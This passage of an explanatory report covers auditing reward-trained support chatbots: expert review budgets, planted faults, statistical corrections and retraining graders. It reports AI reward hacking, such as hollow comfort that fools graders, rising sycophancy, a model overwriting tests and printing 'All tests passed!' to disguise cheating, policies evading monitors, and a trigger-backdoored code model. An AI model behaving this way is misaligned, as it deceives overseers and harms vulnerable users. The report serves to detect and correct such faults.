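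Comparing pairs works less well for long conversations. After the first reply, the simulated user may say different things in each conversation, so by the eighth turn the two chatbots may be dealing with different problems. Auditors can compare the early turns directly and have reviewers judge each conversation's later turns separately.

#### A plain summary of the advice

To separate what the chatbot did from how it said it, auditors can also give reviewers a short, neutral summary of what the chatbot asked, recommended and agreed with before they read the conversation. For the woman whose sister supposedly ruined the wedding, the summary might read: "The assistant agreed that the sister acted out of spite. It did not ask what happened. It suggested cutting off contact." This advice is easier to question without the warm sentences around it.

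The reviewer rates the summary first and the full conversation second. If the second rating is much higher, the wording may have persuaded the reviewer. But in emotional support, the wording is also part of the help, since advice that looks sensible in a summary may be cruel to someone having a panic attack. A large gap is therefore a reason to discuss the conversation, but doesn't by itself prove that the higher rating is wrong.

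A language model could write the summaries, but they might not show an omission that the reviewer needs to notice, so someone should compare a sample of them with the original conversations. The studies of physicians described here did not test this defence, although the results from Spitzer and colleagues make it plausible that changing the presentation can change how often experts accept a mistake.

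#### Follow-up data on users

A transcript alone can't show whether a persuasive conversation helped the user. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to an earlier or later checkpoint and ask about their sleep, mood and relationships after a month. If clinicians prefer the later checkpoint's conversations but its users do no better, the clinicians may have been responding to style, or the benefit may be real but too small for the study to detect.

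Follow-up is slow, and it is impossible with simulated users. People who become more distressed may also be less likely to answer. Follow-up works best as an occasional check on the experts' standards.

### Planted conversations with known faults

Auditors can measure how often reviewers miss faults by mixing in conversations whose faults they already know. For instance, they might remove the chatbot's question about self-harm from a sound conversation, or replace a practical plan with a comforting slogan. They also need sound conversations that several experts have already examined at length. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations are planted, and the auditors leave the planted ones out when they calculate the fault rate.

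The planted conversations give two figures. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of faulty conversations that reviewers flag, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of sound ones that they correctly pass. If the true fault rate is $p$, reviewers can be expected to flag a share

$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

of the conversations. The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. Solving for $p$ gives the same correction as for the combined verdicts of several reviewers, with the false-flag rate written as $1 - Sp$:

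$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use it too, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose reviewers flag 14% of the sampled conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{0.14 - 0.05}{0.60 - 0.05} = \frac{0.09}{0.55} \approx 16.4\%$$

Out of 1,000 conversations, about 164 would be faulty. Reviewers would flag 98 of those and wrongly flag 42 of the 836 sound ones, which gives the observed 140. The observed rate of 14% is close to the true rate of 16.4% only because the 42 false flags offset most of the 66 missed faults.

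#### How many planted conversations are enough

The corrected fault rate is only as reliable as the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate it. If the sensitivity of 0.6 came from 18 of 30 planted faults, its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.75, and the estimated fault rate could be between 13% and 24%. If the specificity came from 95 of 100 sound conversations, its interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.98, and the fault rate could be between 6% and 21% even with sensitivity held at 0.6. The limited sample of real conversations adds further uncertainty.

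Planting sound conversations is therefore as important as planting faulty ones, although auditors may be tempted to plant only faulty ones. If reviewers had a specificity of 0.86, as the lay raters who looked for endorsement did, they would flag 14% of conversations in a sample with no faults. The corrected rate would be zero.

#### When planted faults are easier to notice

A planted fault may be more obvious than one a policy learned during training. An edit can leave an awkward join, and its writer already has a particular fault in mind. A learned fault survived because it looked good to the grader, and it may look good to people for the same reason.

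Wen and colleagues found that software detected planted faults far better than learned ones. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. They then used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise those programs. It scored 99.3% at separating flawed programs from sound ones, where 50% is chance. On programs from the model trained with RLHF, a similar probe did little better than chance. Human reviewers may not show the same gap, but success with planted faults doesn't guarantee success with learned ones.

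If reviewers catch 60% of planted faults but only 35% of learned ones, the corrected fault rate is too low. In the example, the true rate would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%, instead of 16.4%.

Polish can also distort the comparison between high and middling scores. Suppose 20% of conversations are faulty in both groups, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults in middling conversations but only 35% in the more polished top-scoring ones. With a specificity of 0.95, they would flag 16% of the middling conversations and 11% of the top-scoring ones. The auditors would wrongly conclude that the top-scoring conversations were better, even though both groups had the same fault rate. To detect this, auditors need to plant faults in both kinds of conversation and calculate sensitivity separately for each.

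Overrated conversations from earlier audits make more realistic test cases than edited ones, because the policy produced their faults itself. But reviewers have already found these faults, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones reviewers missed. Another option is to train a separate policy against a grader with a planted bias, as in the CHERRL experiments, and use the conversations whose scores the bias inflated. These can serve as test cases even if no reviewer has noticed anything wrong with them, provided that experts who know about the bias confirm that the conversations are worse.

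## What expert hours cost and how to save them

Having three experts read 200 conversations could cost $18,000 for each checkpoint. Auditors can reduce this by having fewer experts read each conversation, letting cheaper readers or a language model choose what the experts see, or using automated scores to get more out of a small number of expert ratings. Most of these methods cause the audit to miss more faults.

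### What other projects spent

HealthBench, a large medical benchmark, took a lot of expert labour. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports another 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 responses. If each grade took two minutes, which is a guess, the grading alone took about 2,000 hours. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of HealthBench's successor, reports that three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review.

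Mental health projects have used smaller panels. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used six clinicians, who completed 478 readings of 151 simulated conversations and filled in 107 rubric entries per reading. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, used ten clinicians, with three rating each conversation.

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 100 mental health professionals to rate 20 short answers each on six criteria and explain their ratings. The median time was 82 minutes, or about four minutes per answer, but a quarter took more than three hours. Even at the median pace, the 2,000 evaluations would take about 137 hours. The main text does not state the professionals' pay.

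It is unclear whether slower readers find more problems. In CounselBench, the slowest quarter of readers found unauthorised medical advice in 20% of answers, the second-slowest quarter in only 7%, and the fastest quarter in 13%.

Pay varies widely. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid their doctors $65 for a session that covered 16 exchanges and took a median of 22 minutes, or about $177 an hour. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) reports $30 an hour for US experts with more than ten years of experience. In *TN-Eval* (2025), one evaluation of a therapy note cost $190. Four of the six annotators in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) were unpaid, and the other two earned 20 RMB an hour, or less than $3.

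### A hypothetical budget for one checkpoint

The $18,000 figure assumes that three experts each read 200 conversations, spend 12 minutes on each one, and earn $150 an hour. That comes to 120 hours of work. The time and pay are hypothetical, but they are close to the figures from Weilnhammer and colleagues, whose doctors would have covered about nine exchanges in 12 minutes.

| Version of the audit | Expert hours | Cost |
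|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, 12 minutes per conversation | 120 | $18,000 |
| One reviewer | 40 | $6,000 |
| Two reviewers | 80 | $12,000 |
| Three reviewers, conversations twice as long | 240 | $36,000 |
| Three reviewers, who each re-read 20 conversations | 132 | $19,800 |
| Three reviewers, plus ten-minute meetings on 80 conversations | 160 | $24,000 |
| Three reviewers, plus 130 planted conversations | 198 | $29,700 |

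Re-reading shows how consistent each reviewer is. The meetings are for adjudicating roughly 80 conversations, the number that at least one reviewer would flag in the earlier example, where a fifth of conversations are faulty and each reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The planted set has 30 faulty and 100 sound conversations, as in the earlier example. Auditors could spread the hours it takes over several checkpoints, but reviewers may get worse at noticing faults as the policy's writing becomes more persuasive.

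Training the reviewers adds less to the cost. A 90-minute session for three people, like the one Jafari and colleagues held for their psychiatrists, would cost $675. The rate of pay matters far more. The basic audit would cost $3,600 at $30 an hour, but $114,000 at $190 per reading, as in *TN-Eval*.

### Second readings only for flagged conversations

Most conversations in the example are sound, so auditors might have one expert read everything and call in others only for conversations the first one flags. With the same assumptions, 40 of the 200 conversations are faulty. The first expert flags 24 of the faulty conversations and 16 of the sound ones. A second expert reads the 40 flagged conversations, and a third settles the roughly 24 cases on which the first two disagree.

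| Procedure | Cost | Faulty conversations found, out of 40 | Sound conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers read everything, majority decides | $18,000 | 26 | 4 |
| One reviewer reads everything | $6,000 | 24 | 16 |
| One reviewer, then others for flagged conversations | $7,900 | 20 | 3 |
| Lay screeners, then three reviewers for flagged conversations | $6,600 | 16 | 1 |

The later readings remove most of the false flags, but nobody rereads the 16 faulty conversations that the first reviewer passed. Auditors can reduce this problem by having a second reviewer read a random 20 of the 160 unflagged conversations, which costs $600. On average, two of the 20 will be faulty. If the second reviewer finds several, the first is missing too many faulty conversations.

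For the price of the full audit, one reviewer could read 600 conversations once instead of 200 three times. That would turn up about 72 faulty conversations instead of 26, along with 48 false flags. This is better for auditors who want to find unknown exploits and can check the flags afterwards.

Relying on a single reviewer is riskier when experts agree less, and agreement differs widely between projects. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.72 and 0.83 on CounselBench's rating scales but close to zero on most of the scales that Jafari and colleagues used. Auditors should therefore run a small pilot with several reviewers before cutting down to one.

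### Non-specialists as a first screen

Trained non-specialists cost less per hour, but a fault they miss never reaches an expert. The last row of the table shows the result of using three screeners at $20 an hour, assuming they catch 60% of every kind of fault and wrongly flag 14% of sound conversations, as lay raters did for endorsement in the study by Chi and colleagues. The screeners then send about 46 conversations to the experts, of which 24 are faulty, and the experts confirm about 16.

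Experience may affect ratings even among professionals. In CounselBench, counsellors with one to three years of experience rated empathy 3.58 out of 5 on average, while those with more than ten years rated it 2.97. The difference is based on only 64 answers, and ratings did not fall steadily with experience. Still, less experienced readers may be poor at spotting hollow sympathy. They are better suited to narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot repeated a sentence or left a direct question unanswered.

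### A language model that chooses what experts read

A language model can rank thousands of conversations by how suspicious they look, so that experts read only those near the top. *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to correct a benchmark of medical calculations. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated the answer to each of 1,047 test questions five times. It reached a stable answer for 887 of them, and for 286 of those, its answer conflicted with the benchmark or it labeled the question unanswerable.

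Three physicians then answered 50 of the most disputed questions, one physician per question, without seeing either label. They agreed with Gemini's answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10, so the screening directed them to real errors. But no physician checked a random sample of the remaining questions, so the study can't show how many errors Gemini missed. Ye and colleagues warn that some errors may never be found if Gemini makes the same mistakes as GPT-4, which helped produce the original labels. The main text doesn't report the physicians' hours or pay.

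An audit runs the same risk if the ranking model resembles the grader. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 top-scoring conversations offer only hollow comfort, and the ranking model rates them as highly as the grader did. It will then rank them as the least suspicious. Experts who read the 100 conversations it ranks as most suspicious will find none of the 50, while a random sample of 100 would include about five.

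Language models have blind spots on this kind of text. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early test of a suicide-risk benchmark in which clinicians chose the rating "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time and the AI judge never did. Some of those ratings may reflect one clinician's opinion, since the clinicians often disagreed. CounselBench used a stricter test, with only sentences that at least two experts had flagged. Most of the AI judges found none of the toxic or incorrect ones.

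K-Bench reports more favourable results. Its judge, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of rubric items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. The comparison favours the judge because a consensus contains less random error than one clinician's answer. The judge did much worse on the severity of suicide risk, matching the consensus in 77.5% of cases.

Screening by a model is safer when the task is easy to define. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search HealthBench's 5,000 conversations for ones about mental health. Clinicians then reviewed the selection in two blinded rounds, leaving 610 conversations. The rounds included hidden conversations already known to be irrelevant, which could reveal a clinician who accepted everything, but not whether the model had missed relevant conversations.

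Auditors can limit the damage from blind spots by using a ranking model from a different developer than the grader's and by reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen conversations. If three reviewers read the 60 conversations the model ranks as most suspect and 40 drawn at random from the tail, they need 60 hours, which costs $9,000. The random sample would include about two of the 50 hollow conversations even if the model couldn't detect any of them.

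### Prediction-powered inference

Auditors who want to know the average quality of conversations can use automated scores without trusting them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023 that combines many cheap predictions with a small set of human labels. Suppose an AI judge scores all $N$ conversations in a log, and experts rate a random $n$ of them on the same scale. If $f$ is the judge's score for a conversation and $y$ is the experts' rating, the estimated average rating is

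$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the average automated score over the whole log, say 0.60. The second is the average difference between the experts' and the judge's scores on the conversations that both rated. If the experts score 0.05 lower on average, the estimate is 0.55. Because the sample is random, its average difference is, in expectation, the same as in the whole log. The correction therefore removes the judge's bias, however large, but not a mistake that the experts share.

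#### Why a tail-only sample gives the wrong correction

The correction fails if the experts read only top-scoring conversations, because that is where a grader's errors gather. Suppose the automated scores come from the training grader, and the experts rate the top 1% of conversations 0.35 lower than the grader did but the rest only 0.047 lower. Auditors who applied the tail's correction to the whole log would get 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, less than half the true average. With a random sample from each group, they can weight the two differences by the size of the groups:

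$$0.01 \times 0.35 + 0.99 \times 0.047 \approx 0.05$$

This again gives 0.55. A random sample from the tail alone works for estimating the average within the tail, provided the first term also covers only the tail.

Most versions of the method also assume that the sampling plan does not depend on earlier results. If reviewers find a fault and then look for similar conversations, they should not include those extra readings in the ordinary formula, although newer versions can handle some plans that change in response to results.

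#### Why a weak grader saves few readings

The simple formula can do worse than the experts' ratings alone. If the automated scores vary as much as the experts' ratings, the formula helps only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.24, auditors using the formula would need about 300 readings to match the precision of 200 without it. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving unreliable automated scores less weight. With the best weight and a very large log, the number of readings needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation.

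The last correlation in the next table is invented, and the others come from published comparisons. Lai and colleagues reported a correlation above 0.24 between Doctor-R1's grader and physicians. *Beyond Empathy* (2025) reports 0.605 between Gemini 2.0 Flash and experts on 500 counselling cases. Both are rank correlations, so the results are approximate.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation with experts | Readings needed to match 200 | Saving with three reviewers |
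|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-R1's grader | 0.24 | 188 | $1,100 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 0.49 | 152 | $4,300 |
| *Beyond Empathy* | 0.605 | 127 | $6,600 |
| Invented, near-perfect judge | 0.90 | 38 | $14,600 |

The saving is smaller still among the highest scores. In the earlier example with normal distributions, the grader's correlation with benefit was 0.71 over the whole log but 0.30 within the top 1%. If experts rated benefit perfectly, using the grader's scores would halve the number of expert readings needed for the whole log, but would reduce it from 200 to 182 within the top 1%. A separate judge that wasn't used in training the policy may do better there. Using either set of scores this way won't reveal an exploit that nobody has noticed, because the method only estimates averages.

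Kim shows how to calculate in advance how many human and automated ratings to collect, and suggests collecting more human ratings where the automated ones predict them poorly. With a judge like K-Bench's, auditors could have experts read a larger share of the conversations that involve suicide risk and a smaller share of those on which the judge and clinicians nearly always agree.

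## What happens when audit findings are fed back into training

Correcting the reward can change what a model learns, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that feeds clinicians' findings about top-scoring conversations back into training and compares the result with an uncorrected run. The Doctor-R1 team came closest when it revised its vetoes after reading consultations. The other evidence comes mainly from medical calculations, single replies and programming tasks, and most of it uses language models instead of experts.

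After an audit, developers can rewrite the rubric, retrain the grader, remove or re-score the flawed conversations, return to an earlier checkpoint, or stop the run. They often need to do more than one of these. For example, returning to an earlier checkpoint with the same grader would probably repeat the fault.

### Rewriting the rubric

The rubric is the easiest thing to change, since a clinician's objection can become a new criterion the same day. Under the invented rubric for the separated user, the chatbot that helped her plan a call to a friend scored 0.58, while the one that offered slogans scored 1.0. Suppose the developers replace the criterion for empathy in every reply with one for responding to the user's distress (weight 3), and count a next step only if it names an action and a day (weight 3). They also add a penalty for repeating a sympathetic phrase (weight −3) and keep the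 one for unsafe advice (weight −4). The helpful chatbot now scores 13/13, or 1.0. The one that offered slogans still gets credit for sympathy and safety, but scores only 7/13, or 0.54.

The policy can then learn to offer the same hollow sympathy in different words each time, which avoids the penalty for repetition and scores 10/13, or 0.77. Auditors therefore need a new sample after every rewrite.

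In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues tested a systematic way to refine rubrics. They scored several strong answers to one prompt with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared the top two and turned what distinguished them into a new or sharper criterion. The team rescored the answers with the revised rubric and repeated the process. For a question about a patient with serious symptoms, two answers had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

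The quality of the compared answers made a difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on health questions with each version of the rubrics, then had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model:

| Rubrics used in training | Share of comparisons won | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
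| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent, varied answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and picked the winners, so the improvement on HealthBench, which uses experts' criteria, is the better evidence. In an audit, clinicians could take GPT-4.1's place by reading two top-scoring conversations on the same scenario, one of them overrated, and writing down the differences the grader missed.

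Some of the new criteria should describe what a conversation must not contain. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and 8.6% to criteria about errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The researchers propose adding negative criteria but have not tested whether this helps. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the developers of the research model DR Tulu add negative rules throughout training, as new exploits appear.

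As well as a verdict, an audit form could ask clinicians to name the flaw in the rubric that may be encouraging a behaviour and to propose a specific change. *AMARIS* (2026), a system for improving rubrics during training, has a language model do both, proposing changes such as deducting a point for unrequested replies of more than three paragraphs. Developers can also look for such flaws before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does.

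### Retraining the grader on expert labels

If the rubric is sound but the grader misapplies it, developers can correct the labels used to train the grader. Ye and colleagues measured how much wrong labels matter, using the medical calculation benchmark they had corrected with Gemini. They trained Qwen3-8B twice with GRPO, on the same 4,593 questions in the same order, rewarding one model for matching the original answers and the other for matching the corrected ones. On 887 test questions, marked against the corrected answers, the first model got 62.6% right and the second 71.4%. Ye and colleagues report a gain of 8.7 points, and they found a clear difference under all nine combinations of training settings they tried.

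The paper calls the corrected test answers physician-aligned, but physicians had checked only 50 of them. Gemini produced the corrected answers for both training and testing. The second model was therefore trained on the test's conventions, including when to say that a question has no answer, which may explain part of its advantage.

The experiment still shows that wrong labels did not cancel out over thousands of examples, although they did less damage than their number might suggest. Ye and colleagues considered about 32% of the original test answers likely to be wrong, yet training on the original labels lowered the score by less than nine points.

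These were medical calculations, not conversations. Each question has one accepted answer, and a program checks the model's answer against it, so there was no learned grader to retrain. A rating of a conversation about grief is a much less certain label. When clinicians disagree on principle, developers have to decide whose standard the grader should learn.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the Hacker, to find replies that a reward model overrated, then used those replies to retrain the reward model. Their main measure of sycophancy was how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For one policy, ordinary training raised this rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the retrained reward model, it rose only to 43.1%, so retraining prevented about three-quarters of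 the increase. But the policy's helpfulness score was lower, at 70.4 instead of 79.2.

An audit produces far fewer examples than a Hacker can. Zhang and colleagues report that adding 5,000 responses from outside the policy to 5,000 of the policy's own did not help a conventional reward model guide training. They mention other teams that succeeded with up to 20 million. Two hundred expert-rated conversations are therefore unlikely to improve a reward model much. If the grader is a general language model, developers can put a few of these conversations in its instructions as examples and use the rest to test the revised grader.

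Both sets need sound conversations as well as overrated ones. If every warm conversation in a set is bad, the grader may learn to penalise warmth.

Developers may gain more by replacing a weak grader. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. With a cheap grader on medical questions, the share of this new credit that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a more capable grader, which was substantially more expensive to run, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

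### Re-scoring conversations before they affect training

The most direct correction changes a conversation's reward before training uses it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such a correction for a model trained mostly on programming tasks. The policy makes 16 attempts at each task. On most coding tasks, a language model that can inspect code and run tests examines all the attempts together. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked solution, such as a published fix that the policy downloaded, the system sets that attempt's reward to zero. The system then recalculates the group's average reward and each attempt's advantage, which is the difference from that average that GRPO uses to update the policy.

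Suppose a group contains eight conversations. One is flawed but has a reward of 0.9, and the other seven are sound but have rewards of 0.5 each. The group average is 0.55, so the flawed conversation has an advantage of +0.35 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.05. Training therefore makes the flaw more common and conversations like the other seven less common.

If the reward of the flawed conversation becomes zero, the average falls to 3.5/8, or 0.4375. Its advantage is now −0.44, and each of the others has +0.06. The order of the steps makes a difference for the seven sound conversations, as a comparison with two other corrections shows:

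| Treatment of the flawed conversation | Its advantage | Advantage of each sound conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Set its advantage to zero but keep the old average | 0 | −0.05 |
| Remove it and recalculate the average | None | 0 |
| Set its reward to zero and recalculate the average | −0.44 | +0.06 |

With the second treatment, training still discourages the sound conversations because their scores are lower than one that was undeserved. Removing the flawed conversation avoids this, but the remaining seven rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from this group.

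Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In this example, the flawed conversation's advantage would then go from +2.65 to −2.65. Any corrected reward below 0.5 would have the same effect, so developers who use these versions can't soften the penalty by choosing 0.4 instead of zero.

Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, not counting any that the grader missed. Xiaomi had also removed leaked solutions from the training environments and restricted network access, so the low rate can't show how much correcting the rewards contributed.

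### Why clinicians' findings arrive too late

Clinicians can't make this correction themselves, because GRPO updates the policy on each group of conversations soon after the policy produces them. Doctor-R1's training produced 448 consultations every 67 minutes. One clinician would need about 90 hours to read them, at 12 minutes each. Changing a stored score a week later doesn't undo the update already made with it, and by then the policy may produce quite different conversations.

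Human findings therefore have to act through the grader or the training data. A finding built into the grader can affect every later conversation. *OPD Before RL* shows how this might work. It used phrase matching to find responses in the logs that claimed to meet the rubric. A language model then regraded those responses, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for the claims alone. In one case this cut the score from 0.83 to 0.40. The paper used the procedure to measure inflated scores, but developers could apply the same rule during training.

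A clinician might notice that the model keeps saying it will "find a way through this together" without suggesting a practical step. Developers could instruct the grader to quote the practical step before giving credit for one. Before training with the new instruction, they should use it to re-score the audited conversations and check that the overrated ones get lower scores and the good ones don't.

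Changing the data is slower. Xiaomi audits the model's attempts offline throughout training and uses the findings to fix the training environments. It also used early experiments to write examples in which the model recognises its faulty reasoning, corrects the turn and continues correctly. Xiaomi says that adding these examples to an earlier stage of training improved the model's behaviour, but it gives no figures. A clinician could similarly take a conversation that was scored too highly, rewrite the turn where the chatbot stopped helping and let the conversation continue from there. If simulated users accept empty reassurance too readily, developers can change the scenarios so that the users object to it.

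### Returning to an earlier checkpoint or stopping the run

After developers repair the grader, the policy still has what it learned from the faulty one. Training with the new reward may gradually remove the fault, or developers can resume from a checkpoint saved before the fault spread.

Mahmoud and colleagues report a case where an earlier checkpoint was better than the final one. With the cheap grader, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 around step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward kept rising, so it didn't show the decline.

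The same study also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy wrote answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measured how much less probable those answers were when the policy was given only the question. This gap normally narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it. With the cheap grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. Developers could use this signal to decide when to pay for an expert audit, although nobody appears to have tested it on supportive conversations.

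Auditing early costs much less than discarding training later. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model. Throwing away half of such a run would waste about $1.3 million, about 70 times the cost of the hypothetical $18,000 audit.

There may be no good checkpoint to return to. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final model from the medical run that used the better grader. Model judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges from the same three model families without the rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. If experts find this pattern at every checkpoint they sample, developers should stop the run and rewrite the rubric before training further.

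### Whether penalties remove a fault or hide it

After an audit, developers may build an automatic detector for a fault it finds and penalise every conversation the detector flags. The model being trained can then improve its score by dropping the fault or by learning to evade the detector, and experiments have produced both results.

Beigi and colleagues had the more encouraging one. They trained a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity, while the Hacker learned to evade it. They then froze the Auditor and used it to reduce suspicious rewards in ordinary training:

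$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is the Auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a reply is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the reward is reduced. With $\gamma = 2$, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.71 if $A$ is 0.89, the Auditor's average estimate for genuine replies, and to 0.04 if $A$ is 0.21, its average for exploits. The method almost eliminated the rise in sycophancy with little loss of helpfulness, and did better than retraining the reward model.

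Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually work around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every reply. But the Auditor is also fixed at this stage, so its success depends on whether its training covered the kinds of evasion the policy might use. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the Auditor may miss faults that come from the preference data. If human raters preferred flattery, for instance, the Auditor could classify it as genuine.

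Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that simple penalties for cheating often failed. They trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. When a language-model judge penalised suspected cheating, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. It also added explanations and printed messages such as "All tests passed!", which made the cheating look legitimate. A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a monitor.

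The pattern of a detector's mistakes mattered more than its accuracy. Wong and colleagues found that simulated detectors with random errors suppressed cheating as well as or better than real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. The model being trained can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, such as a judge's tendency to believe explanations, but not a random one. An expert-designed check for hollow comfort would have the same weakness if it always accepted conversations that contain a question.

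Harsher penalties reduced cheating but increased the policy's incentive to evade detection, and in some runs the policy stopped solving problems properly. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training. With detectors that read the policy's internal activity, this kept the policy from changing that activity to evade them, although some runs still cheated in ways the detectors had missed from the start. It did not help with language-model judges.

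Another of their experiments was closer to supportive conversation. Patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The grader gave full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer, but half reward for agreeing with a mistaken patient. Sycophancy fell to the level of a model trained without this loophole when the researchers used a more sensitive detector, easier questions, and either a stronger judge or the removal of flagged answers. Accuracy fell little or not at all. This is good evidence that penalties can remove a fault, because the researchers could use the physician's answers to measure it independently of the detector.

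Supportive conversations have no correct answers to check against, so a fall in the number of flags is hard to interpret. Suppose a detector flags 20% of top-scoring conversations before a penalty and 4% afterwards, all correctly. If it caught 80% of faulty conversations before the penalty but only 20% afterwards, the true share of faulty conversations fell by only a fifth, from 25% to 20%, while flags fell by four-fifths.

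Experts have to read a new random sample that includes unflagged conversations to find out what the training changed. They should also check whether the policy is still learning, because a change that merely slows learning will slow exploitation too. For this reason, *Rubric Dropout*, which describes a method that leaves out some criteria at random during training, tracks the reward on the full rubric.

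### A separate panel whose labels never enter training

Experts who did not help repair the grader are better placed to test the repair. If the grader learned to recognise hollow comfort from one group's labels, its agreement with that group partly reflects what it learned from them. Developers can have a second group of clinicians rate a separate sample, and keep those ratings out of the rubric, the grader's examples and the training data.

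No published study appears to have tested such a panel on training conversations. The closest equivalent is the set of three stronger models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as judges but not in the reward.

Judges kept out of training can still be easy to mislead. Wong and colleagues showed answers from a policy trained against one judge to three others not used in its training. Accuracy fell by 43% for the first judge and by 30% to 34% for the others. Clinicians on two panels may likewise share a weakness for confident, sympathetic writing. The second panel should therefore include people with different training and clinical approaches. It also needs its own planted conversations to measure how many faults it misses.

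The panel can also lose its independence when developers use its ratings to choose between repairs. Suppose they try ten repairs and ask the panel to rate 100 top-scoring conversations from each. If all ten repaired policies have a true fault rate of 20%, each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest estimate will average about 14%. Developers who pick that repair and report its result will claim an improvement that doesn't exist. They should use other reviewers to choose the repair and have the panel rate only the chosen one.

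The main drawback is lost training data. If developers reserve 60 of 200 expert-rated conversations for the panel, they have 30% fewer to learn from. At the earlier rates, those 60 cost $5,400. If all 200 are chosen at random from the top 1% and reviewers recognise every fault, reserving 60 lowers the developers' chance of learning about a fault found in 1% of that top 1% from 87% to 76%.

Sixty conversations are also too few to confirm most repairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 20% to 10%, the panel would have to read about 200 conversations before the repair and 200 after it. With three reviewers, each round would cost another $18,000. A developer who can't afford that could reserve the panel for major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

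Once the developers have made a decision and recorded the panel's result, they can use the old ratings to improve the grader and draw a new sample for the next test. If the panel finds something dangerous, such as a chatbot that ignores a threat of suicide, the developers should act on it at once. Those conversations then become training material, so the panel needs new ones to judge whether the fix worked.
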